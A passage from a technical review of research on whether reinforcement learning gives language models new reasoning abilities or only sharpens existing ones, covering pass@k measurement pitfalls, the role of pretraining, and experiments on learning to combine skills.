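That advantage depends on the budget. With the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems, although the mixture with 80% RL still had the best pass@1. Mid-training seems to have helped RL find its first solutions sooner, without limiting what RL could eventually solve. In every case, the model still learned the basic operations in pretraining.

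### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, studied the starting point in a more ordinary language model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and other material, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they ran RL directly, SFT on worked solutions, or SFT followed by RL on the same questions.

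After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, from about 2% to about 18%. With 10 billion or more tokens, direct RL matched SFT followed by RL, although the model had never trained on a worked solution.

Direct RL raised both pass@1 and coverage (pass@32). When SFT came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32 considerably, and RL then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL could only refine them, whereas a model trained directly with RL had to find its own.

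The results also fit a simpler explanation. Both routes ended with similar pass@32, and "expansion" here means a gain in coverage over the model RL started from. RL may therefore appear to expand coverage in one route and sharpen the model in the other only because SFT had already expanded coverage there.

Two results from Bansal and colleagues cast doubt on their further suggestion that, as a general rule, SFT restricts exploration. When they trained on all the solutions, about 23 per question, SFT alone achieved higher pass@32 than direct RL. When they averaged an SFT update and an RL update at every step, the model had the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per question, though its pass@1 was somewhat lower. SFT can evidently broaden the range of problems a model can solve, depending on how varied the examples are and how training combines them with RL.

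A rise in pass@32 is also compatible with pure sharpening. For the problem that the base model solves once in 1,024 attempts, sharpening with w = 32 raises pass@32 from 3% to 63% without adding any new solutions. Testing at a few thousand attempts would better distinguish the explanations. The base checkpoints also could not reliably follow question-and-answer instructions, so the researchers tested them with eight worked examples in the prompt, while the RL-trained models needed none. If the examples did not fully make up for this weakness, some of the gain from direct RL may have come from learning to answer in the required form.

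The early results also depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed with some seeds, and the reported curves show the successful runs. At 4 billion tokens, a good run and a bad one had nearly identical training rewards, but the bad one hardly improved pass@1 on GSM8K and lowered pass@32.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, direct RL scored lower than SFT followed by RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining narrowed this gap and increased the gain from RL. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters improved its scores before and after RL but did not increase the gain. This is good evidence that relevant data can matter more than size. However, the added text included more than a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so it may have taught the model some of what SFT normally teaches before RL.

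### Formats and habits that RL inherits

Two studies from early 2025 had already suggested that the results of RL depend on what the model has already learned. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on known mixtures of mathematical datasets with recognisable solution formats. Solutions in TinyGSM are short programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 also use code but in a different style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary prose.

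During RL on GSM8K, a model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the training questions. Most of its gain in pass@1 came during that switch, and pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. A stronger penalty on drift from the base model preserved some of the other formats and kept pass@64 stable, while pass@1 was similar.

RL usually moved a model to the format that had been most accurate before RL, but not always. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and RL moved it to TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new model began with a similar split and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1 and its accuracy fell. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the three-format mixture moved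 to prose, which had been its rarest format. The pretraining mixture therefore determines which formats RL can select, but neither a format's frequency nor its accuracy reliably predicts which one RL will select.

Choosing a format is also a small part of solving a problem. After RL only on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter models also improved on MATH500, in one case from 33.4% to 43.6%, which suggests they learned more than a preferred format.

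In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical RL on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before RL, Qwen more often checked its results, backtracked from failed attempts, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target.

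The researchers tested whether these habits caused the difference by fine-tuning Llama on examples that displayed them. Llama then improved under RL about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, while examples with empty or meaningless reasoning of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%. Continuing Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits also let it match Qwen, but using a control text with few of them did not.

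The controls are strong evidence that the habits mattered, at least for this puzzle, which mostly involves trying combinations and checking them. They also count against a strict reading of the third view, because a very small amount of training after Llama's original pretraining changed the result.

Later work supports the claim that RL selects from what a model has already learned, but not the claim that this is all RL can do. In *Select and Improve*, a model trained on both forward and backward reasoning learned through RL which to use on each type of problem. But Abdulsalam and colleagues' model used what it had learned in pretraining to develop shortcuts that its pretraining data never contained.

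### Small models and synthetic problems

The studies that control pretraining most tightly use very small models. Zhang and colleagues' model had 100 million parameters, and the one in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a study of logic tasks, had 107 million. Model size can change the outcome, as it did when Zhao and colleagues' larger model ended up answering in prose. Bansal and colleagues found the same gain from RL at 1 and 4 billion parameters, but both sizes are far smaller than the largest models. There is little reason to expect a figure such as 1% exposure to hold elsewhere.

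Synthetic problems also make transfer easier than it would be in real mathematics. A 20-operation problem in Zhang and colleagues' data uses the same arithmetic as a 10-operation one, only more of it. Proving a harder theorem may require a lemma or construction that easier proofs never use, and the number of steps would then be a poor guide to whether the model knows enough to prove it.

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) gives some evidence that the training itself carries over to other tasks. RL on rule-generated problems, including ones from the generator that Zhang and colleagues adapted, improved ordinary language models on questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia, though training on real questions of this kind worked better. These models had already been through broad pretraining, so the results don't show how much of it they needed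 to benefit from the synthetic problems.

### Finding the edge before training

Zhang and colleagues defined their ranges by what the base model solved in 128 attempts. The "edge of competence" can therefore be identified without seeing where RL worked, which keeps the explanation from being circular. They recommend choosing problems that a model fails on the first attempt but solves within many attempts, and choosing again as the model improves.

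*KARL* (2026) describes agents that search for information and were trained with a similar filter. Before each round of RL, its developers removed questions that the model always solved or never solved. The trained model still solved some of the questions it had never solved before. This suggests that, outside arithmetic too, practice on problems at the edge of a model's ability can help it solve problems beyond that edge.

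A base model that fails every test problem can still solve a few of the training problems. Qu trained three small models to perform two operations on strings of digits, but not to combine them. None solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. RL then failed completely on two of the models, but raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, from 0% to 48% on single attempts. Qu later found that, before RL, Gemma solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough to get learning started.

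Bansal and colleagues propose the base model's pass@k as a quick predictor, since checkpoints with higher scores before RL also had higher scores after it. This is a weak test because a better checkpoint would stay ahead even if RL raised every score by the same amount. The correlation is therefore of little use for predicting where RL will help most.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) make the most precise prediction in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They pretrained small models on 9 million games. In one example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so the best choice after two failures with the key is to switch tools. They controlled how often the pretraining games showed this switch, then ran RL.

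Nearly every run learned to switch for all nine of the rules tested, or for none. The outcome was predicted from the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one rollout makes the switch and wins. With about 10 expected successful groups, a run had a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch. The chance rose to one in two with 35 and nine in ten with 80.

With groups of eight and a success rate of 1 in 1,024, a run would need about 4,500 groups to expect 35 successful ones. Those 4,500 groups would fill about 35 updates of the size Yue and colleagues used. This estimate assumes that all the problems teach the same skill. In the puzzle world, one success with the hammer taught the model something about every obstacle, but a success on one of 4,500 unrelated mathematics problems won't teach it something about all the others.

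When the switch appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in pretraining, no run learned it with the original RL budget. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. The failures at the original budget were therefore only partly due to pretraining, which made the first successes rare. The RL runs were also too short to produce enough of them.

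Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that changing the learning rate or optimiser could double or triple the number of successful groups needed, so the figure of 35 is specific to their setup. They could not test it on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, because that model did not play whole games reliably enough. Predictions are even less precise for ordinary mathematics problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined problems that two 1.5-billion-parameter models rarely solved. Independent RL runs tended to improve performance on the same problems, but the results of existing RL-trained models predicted these gains better than anything the researchers could measure before RL.

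## How to tell a newly solved problem from a rarely solved one

Researchers on every side of the dispute count the problems a model solves after RL but not before. Several measurement flaws can distort this count, some by hiding real gains and others by making the base model's rare successes look like new abilities.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one at least once. A base model's guesses are better than random. Counting lucky answers as solutions therefore tends to make the base model look better at large k, which favours the sharpening view.

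Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@K. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attempt counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. If D of n attempts pass both tests, then

CoT-pass@K = 1 − C(n − D, K) / C(n, K),

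which is the usual pass@k estimator with a stricter count of successes.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by RL. Because there were too many solutions to read by hand, an 8-billion-parameter model judged each one several times. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up at large k, as Yue and colleagues had found with other models. Under CoT-pass@K, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is better evidence because that contest took place after the base model's training data cutoff. The difference was small on MATH500, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

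Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only the final answer can favour sound reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups, GRPO gives sound reasoning an average advantage of (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, which is positive whenever α exceeds β. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the average advantage is about +1.46 for sound attempts and −0.36 for unsound ones. But this advantage only reinforces sound reasoning that the model already samples, so the theorem is compatible with pure sharpening.

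The main weakness of this measure is that the judge can accept faulty reasoning. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning in 5% of attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of those. Then one attempt in 1,000 is wrongly counted as sound, and 1,024 attempts have a 64% chance of including at least one such mistake. Requiring several judgements to agree makes this less likely, and the RL-trained model still scored well under that rule. But the judge might make the same mistake every time, and repeated judgements would not catch that.

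Luck can also make the RL-trained model look better than it is. *What Outcome RL Buys* examined 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model in a pair had solved. Only 3.5% of them, about five, held up when the author resampled the models or read the solutions.

### Problems chosen because the base model failed them

A problem that the base model solves on average once in 1,024 attempts has a 78% chance of showing no success in 256 samples. With 1,000 such problems, a first test of 256 samples each would label about 779 as unsolved, and the same model would solve about 172 of those in a second test with 256 new samples each. If an RL run had taken place between the two tests, those 172 problems would look newly solved even if RL had changed nothing. This error favours the claim that RL expands what a model can solve.

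Models can solve many of the problems they have repeatedly failed if they get more attempts. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. With no further training, the model solved 19% of them in another 128 attempts at each. In *Steepest Paths First*, a much smaller model failed 50 problems 64 times each, then gave the right answer to 48% of them at least once in its next 192 attempts.

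The remedy is to resample the base model on the problems it failed, giving it as many attempts as the RL-trained model gets. The effect of training is how much higher the RL-trained model's solve rate is than the base model's on this second run. If an RL-trained model solved 30% of the 779 problems above, the effect would be 8 percentage points, because the base model would have solved 22% when resampled.

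*What Outcome RL Buys* uses a related control. It takes the RL-trained model's score on problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts, and subtracts the base model's score on problems that the RL-trained model failed in all eight. For two equally good models, the difference is zero on average. Across 20 published RL models, it was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Unlike resampling the base model, this method lets real losses cancel out real gains.

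*PRISM* (2026) concludes that RL expands what a model can solve, because the pass rate on a set of code problems rose steadily from zero during training. If the model had failed these problems at first only by bad luck, the pass rate would have jumped once, at the first retest, so training probably did help. Without more samples from the base model, however, we cannot tell how many of the problems it was really unable to solve.

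The number of successes also matters. Suppose a model solves a problem in none of 256 attempts before training and in c of 256 afterwards. Suqin Yuan and colleagues point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that if the model's true success rate has not changed, the chance that all c successes fall in the later test is C(256, c)/C(512, c). This is 50% for one success and about 3% for five. Many studies, including *Flat-RLVR*, count a problem as newly solved after one success.

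### MATH-Beyond

Base models solve nearly every problem on standard benchmarks given enough attempts, so in *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from problems that these models fail to solve. They started with 53,682 school-level competition problems and removed those with ambiguous answers, then those that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved within 16 attempts. They took a random sample of the rest and kept only those for which a much stronger model reproduced the listed answer. Finally, they tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, giving each model 1,024 attempts at every remaining problem.

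This left 181 problems that at least one model failed, including 41 that all 11 base models failed. They are not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of 4 out of 10. To test a training method, researchers take the problems that its base model failed and count how many the trained model solves in 1,024 attempts. The last column of the table is calculated from the total number of the 181 problems that each model solved.

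| Trained model | Method | Base model failed | Newly solved | Solved before but not after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 115 | 6 (5%) | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B v1 | RL | 115 | 9 (8%) | 31 |
| ProRL-1.5B v2 | RL | 115 | 11 (10%) | 38 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RL | 99 | 21 (21%) | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) | 13 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues define every newly solved problem as an expansion and report no second sample from the base models. In Labiad and colleagues' test, untrained models solved 19% of previously failed problems, so chance alone might explain the RL models' rates of 5% to 21%. Skywork's result looks the most promising, and its developers encouraged exploration during training. But the model gained 21 problems and lost 25, which is roughly what two samples from equally good models would show. The gains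 from distillation are far too large to be due to chance, but the distilled models started from different base models and the comparison is not controlled.

The benchmark is therefore a good source of hard problems, but a positive score alone does not prove expansion. Researchers do not seem to have published later scores on it. Anyone who uses the benchmark should resample the base model, preferably at more than one temperature. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sampled most models at a temperature of 0.6, which may be too low to show what a base model can do in 1,024 attempts.

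### Prompts that hold the base model back

A base model may fail because the prompt makes it less likely to reason, or because it never gives its answer in the format the checker accepts. RL quickly corrects these faults, and the correction can look like a new ability.

*Steepest Paths First* shows how large the effect can be. The researchers used Qwen3-0.6B, a small post-trained model that can reason at length before it answers. A "no-think" template suppresses that reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section. They trained the model with RL for 100 steps under this template, then tested it with thinking off and on. The middle columns cover 250 of the harder MATH problems. The last column covers the 50 problems that the base model had failed 64 times with thinking off, and counts only solutions whose reasoning a judge accepted.

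| Model | Thinking | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Sound solution in 192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | Off | 25.8% | 89.6% | 16% |
| After RL | Off | 62.9% | 92.8% | 52% |
| Before RL | On | 61.4% | 92.8% | 50% |
| After RL | On | 68.6% | 93.2% | 60% |

With thinking off, RL raised the share of hard problems with a sound solution by 36 percentage points, a pattern like the one Wen and colleagues reported. Turning thinking on and doubling the token limit raised the share by 34 points without any training. When both models had thinking on and the higher limit, the RL model led by 10 points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 20.

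The researchers also identified six directions in which small weight changes most affect what the model writes, using only the base model's own outputs, without answers or rewards. They then kept only the part of RL's weight change that lay along those directions. With this part alone, the model produced sound solutions to 56% of the hard problems, slightly more than with the full change. Most of the apparent gain in coverage thus came from drawing out behavior the base model already had.

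This is a strong reason to be careful with templates, but it does not refute Wen and colleagues. The coverage result comes from one training run of a very small model, while Wen and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter base model that has no such switch. RL also did more than bring out the existing habit. When the researchers changed a digit in a partial solution, the share of continuations that still reached the right answer rose from 8.8% before RL to between 43% and 53% after it.

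Token limits can hold a model back in the same way. *What Outcome RL Buys* selected problems on which RL-trained models did better than base models within 4,000 tokens, then scored both on separate samples. The RL-trained models scored 0.68 and the base models 0.44, but the base models scored 0.80 when they had 64,000 tokens. The number of interactions also matters for tool-using agents, so some researchers report pass@(k,T), where T is the number of interactions allowed.

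The answer checker can also make newly solved and rarely solved problems harder to tell apart. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list seven common faults, such as reading only the first boxed answer when the model later corrects it. RL trains models to give answers that a checker accepts, so these faults usually put the base model at a disadvantage. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, RL helped one model more on problems where the base model had more often failed to give a final answer.

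Sampling settings matter for the same reason. Labiad and colleagues re-examined a method that asks a model first for useful concepts and then for solutions. Its reported advantage over repeated sampling disappeared when they let the comparison model sample from more of its likely tokens. All of these faults make a new method look better than it is.

### Gains hidden by an average

Average pass@k can also hide gains. If RL makes 38 problems solvable and 152 others unsolvable, the average falls despite the 38 gains. A fall in the average therefore overstates the evidence for the sharpening view.

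Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set and tested it with 256 attempts on each of 976 problems from three other benchmarks. On two of those benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth pass, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and a model with that rate is practically certain to solve the problem in 256 attempts. Further training on the problem, which some researchers call overtraining, cannot raise its pass@256, but it can concentrate probability on a few familiar solutions and make other problems harder to solve. This reasoning sometimes fails, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,024 will occasionally produce a success in a group of eight.

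The base model had failed 265 of the 976 problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once, but only 27 more than once and only three at least five times. Across six checkpoints, about half of the 265 problems were solved at least once. A problem with a constant success rate of 1 in 1,024 would be solved at least once 78% of the time without any training. Suqin Yuan and colleagues did not resample the base model, so chance could explain many of these gains. The losses are more convincing, since the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

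Their training experiment is better evidence. When they updated the model only on problems whose eight rollouts had all failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both Minerva and OlympiadBench. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves no learning signal when every rollout fails. They instead gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. Each update therefore made the sampled wrong answers less likely and left more probability for all other answers, including correct ones not yet sampled. This may only have made the output more varied, as a higher temperature would. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so testing the base model at higher temperatures would help show whether that explains the gain. They also report only one run per method.

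To show where the losses fall, Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, divides problems by how often the base model solves them:

| Regime | Base model's success rate |
|---|---|
| Solved-easy | Above 60% per attempt |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% per attempt |
| Boundary | Below 10% per attempt, but above 40% in 256 attempts |
| Out-of-reach | At most 40% in 256 attempts |

A success rate of about 1 in 500 separates the last two regimes, so a problem with a true rate of 1 in 1,024 counts as out of reach. Zhou used one set of base samples to assign problems to regimes and another to measure the base model's coverage, so that chance results in the first set would not bias the measurement.

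In three GRPO runs on olympiad problems, overall pass@256 barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.3%, but it fell by 39 points on boundary problems. Zhou then replaced the GRPO update with a penalty on drift from the base model whenever none of eight base samples succeeded. This removed the loss on boundary problems and raised overall pass@256 to 73.0%, but neither version produced more than a few correct solutions to out-of-reach problems. The experiment is good evidence that RL damages rare abilities and that training can protect them, but it provides no evidence that RL creates new ones. The paper's counts of lost problems should be treated with some caution, because it lists about 654 per run among boundary problems but only about 201 overall.

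### Conclusions from a handful of problems

Even a well-matched comparison can involve too few problems to be conclusive. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a new training method may create new capabilities, partly because a model trained with it solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model had solved. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a gain of 5.9 points over a base model at 256 attempts on AIME problems, but the interval runs from −0.3 to +10.7, which includes zero.

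Small tests can mislead in the other direction too. Verma describes cancelling a long RL run after a test on 30 problems. The base model solved 20 of them within 64 attempts, and the RL-trained model solved none of the other ten. Solving none of ten is still consistent with RL solving as many as a quarter of the problems that its base model fails. Verma therefore presents the result as decisive for only one training setup.

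### AI proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. The models could not have copied the proofs from their training data, because no proofs existed, and they could not have produced valid proofs by a lucky guess. AI systems can therefore find solutions that no human had written down.

An AI system finding a proof that is new to mathematicians does not show that RL made the proof possible. These systems combine pretraining, several kinds of later training and a great deal of computation during the search, and any of these may have been essential. The proof may also be a long chain of steps that the base model takes fairly often.

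A useful comparison would run the pre-RL model on the same problem with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. No laboratory has published such a comparison for any of these proofs.

### What a convincing test must report

- How often the base model solves the chosen problems in fresh samples, with as many attempts as the RL-trained model gets.
- How many successes lie behind each newly solved problem, and how many problems the model has lost.
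- Results for both models with the template, token limit and temperature that suit each of them best.
- A check of the reasoning, or a task that a model cannot pass by guessing.
- Which problems RL trained on, and whether it ever rewarded a correct solution to the test problems.
- Results from several training runs, with confidence intervals that reflect the number of problems.

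## Whether knowing every step is enough to learn the whole solution

Researchers who build their own tasks avoid many measurement problems because they decide what a model learns before RL. They still reach opposite conclusions about whether RL teaches models to combine skills. Yuan and colleagues taught a model individual string functions and found that RL then taught it to nest them. Others taught models every step they needed, ran the same kind of RL on combined problems and saw no improvement.

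### Choosing and improving a strategy

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with results wrapping around after 10. Each problem renames the numbers at random, to make the model's existing arithmetic less useful. Evaluation problems give a number and a list of operations and ask for the result. Inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number.

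A model can solve both evaluation and inversion problems by working forwards or backwards. Working forwards suits evaluation. Doing so on an inversion problem means carrying an unknown x through every operation and then solving an equation, so it is easier to start from the result and undo the operations one at a time.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five operations. One version was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture of both. All three scored about 80% on problems of that length. The researchers then ran RL on problems with six to nine operations. The table shows accuracy on new problems of this longer length.

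| Worked solutions before RL | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The researchers identify two mechanisms, strategy selection and strategy improvement. In selection, the model learns which strategy suits which type of problem, and the mixed model did this within about 40 updates. Improvement is slower and makes a strategy more reliable. For example, the backward-only model went from 39% to 96% on inversion problems. Improvement needed harder problems than SFT had used. When RL used only problems with two to five operations, both single-strategy models got slightly worse on the longer problems, while the mixed model still rose to 60% through selection.

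The single-strategy models stalled even though they were getting rewards. There are only 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right 9% of the time, and the models stalled at about 11%, which is barely better. Even with pure guessing, 53% of groups of eight would contain at least one correct answer. But lucky guesses share no working method that RL could reinforce. Learning therefore depends on how often the model samples a sound solution, which can be much less often than it gets the right answer.

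### Chains of sub-problems

The same researchers also chained problems together, so that the answer to each part became an input to the next. They fine-tuned one model on ordinary problems plus two-part chains, and another on ordinary problems alone. They then trained both models with RL on chains of three to five parts. The model that had seen two-part chains improved substantially, but the other did not improve, even though it could solve the parts separately. The researchers conclude that RL "does not learn composition from scratch" and say this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

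However, the two experiments started RL under different conditions. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-function problems before it practised any combinations, so it must sometimes have nested functions correctly. RL then trained it on pairs, the shortest combinations. In *Select and Improve*, the shortest chains in RL had three parts, so a model that could occasionally join two parts would have received no reward for doing so. Running RL on two-part chains would have been a closer comparison.

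### Measuring steps and whole solutions separately

Qu proposes two measurements to predict what RL will do. One is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within an affordable number of attempts. The other is how reliably it performs each step when told exactly what to do, scored by its weakest step. Together they define three regimes:

| Regime | Whole solutions | Single steps | What should help |
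|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Common enough to sample | Reliable | Ordinary RL |
| Composition-limited | Rare or never sampled | Reliable | RL if some solutions are within reach, otherwise worked compositions, easier problems first or process rewards |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or never sampled | Unreliable | SFT or mid-training on the missing steps |

If a model often solves whole problems but seems to fail at the steps, Qu suggests first checking the test of those steps, because the model may be using different ones.

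Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. In that order, they turn 41827 into 18274 and then 48274. Each problem combines two to four such operations, and a solution earns the reward only if every intermediate string is right, which rules out lucky guesses.

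In the earlier experiment, RL helped only Gemma-3-1B among three small models that had mastered both operations but never practised combining them. Qu then repeated the experiment after fine-tuning the models on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two operations. The table shows single-attempt accuracy before and after RL.

| Model | No worked compositions | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
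| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Qu ran the same tests on models that had practised only the digit-moving operation. After 300 worked compositions, these models still scored 0% or 1% on the other operation by itself. Yet they used it correctly inside a few complete solutions, and RL raised their accuracy from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. A test of isolated steps can therefore miss a step that a model performs only in context. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a study of questions that combine memorised facts with new ones in the prompt, concludes that RL builds combined strategies only after SFT has taught each skill separately. Qu's results show that this rule does not hold everywhere.

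Across all 18 combinations of model and earlier training, success on whole problems before RL was a much better predictor of improvement than success on single steps. Nine models solved at least one test problem before RL, and all nine improved. Of the other nine, eight stayed at zero. The exception was Gemma, which had solved a few of the training problems. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that measuring single steps improves the prediction.

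Very few successes can be enough for RL to start learning. One of the Gemma models trained on a single operation started with an average success rate of about 0.1%, close to the 1 in 1,024 of the running example, and reached 23%. But its early successes were concentrated on three of the 150 test problems, each of which it solved about once in 20 attempts. Groups of rollouts can find successes at that rate, so RL can start from a few such problems even when the average is very low.

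The models sometimes learned only narrow skills. After 100 worked compositions and RL, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 31.1% of test problems on a single attempt and 32.2% within 64 attempts. It therefore solved some problems nearly every time and failed almost all the others every time, which suggests that it had learned particular sequences of operations rather than how to combine operations in general. All three models have fewer than two billion parameters, and problems with two operations on digits are much simpler than a mathematical proof.

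Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, found the same dependence on first successes in Yuan and colleagues' string task. They trained a small network on chains of one and two operations, then ran RL on chains of five. The network never sampled a correct solution and learned nothing, even with twice the usual number of rollouts. Knowing how to combine two operations was evidently not enough for it to start learning chains of five.

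A short round of SFT fixed this without any human solutions. The model predicted the result of each operation, and a program joined these predictions into a worked solution for the whole chain. Only 77% of the solutions were correct, but after training on them the model sampled enough successes for RL to improve it steadily. The same method helped much less with short Python programs, where RL already worked without it. RL after SFT reached 55.6% with half the computing budget, while RL alone needed the full budget to reach 54.3%.

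### Practising skills apart and testing them together

The RL training in these experiments included combined problems, but an earlier and widely cited negative result comes from training without them. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills, with separate problems for each skill, and tested it on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often improved a lot, rising by nearly 70 points from 13% on a task about rotated polygons, for example. Accuracy on combined problems mostly improved by about 6 points or less. The largest gains on combined problems, 7.5 and 15 points, came from closely related skills, and they shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a similar one.

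Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to the training data, which never rewarded combining skills. This is plausible, because their own model also failed to nest functions after RL on single functions. But some combined problems in *OMEGA* also need an idea that neither skill supplies. In one example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that found every real root of both polynomials would find none in common. Failing this problem therefore does not show that a model cannot combine steps it knows, because it may not know all the steps.

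*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison, using tasks that really are sequences of known operations. A model had to update a data structure, such as a list or a search tree, by inserting and deleting items. One version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct practised single operations, and another practised sequences of them. Both trained on problems with lengths of 5 to 10 and were tested on lengths of up to 30.

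Training on sequences of operations improved performance on sequences and usually on single operations too. Training on single operations improved performance on those, but helped little with sequences, and hardly at all when insertions and deletions alternated. The difference was largest on a task that splits a list repeatedly, summarises the pieces and merges the summaries. Every model was nearly perfect at the individual operations, but as the lists grew, the model trained on them separately soon fell to almost zero on the whole task. The model trained on whole tasks also declined sharply but did much better. In a small test of tool use, training on single function calls also transferred poorly to requests that needed several.

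The two versions had the same number of training updates, but the model trained on sequences got more practice at each operation because each sequence contains several. That extra practice could explain some of its lead on insertions and deletions, but it cannot explain much of its lead on the splitting-and-merging task, where there was almost no room to improve on the individual operations.

He and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the asymmetry. If ε is the error rate on single operations, then

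chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

where C measures how much more often the whole task puts the model in particular situations than the single-operation training did. For a task with T steps, C is at least T. With an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, the bound on failure is 30% at best. If some situation is only a tenth as common in the single-operation training as it is among the steps of the whole task, C is at least 300 and the bound guarantees nothing. Going the other way is easier. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the answer, a model that solves 90% of whole tasks can get the first step wrong at most 10% of the time. This explains why single-step practice may fail to transfer, but not that it must.

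*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers removed a third of the functions from a model's RL training, along with every combination that used them. Putting the functions back individually did little to improve performance on longer combinations, but putting back combinations restored much of the lost performance.

### Joining ordinary mathematics problems

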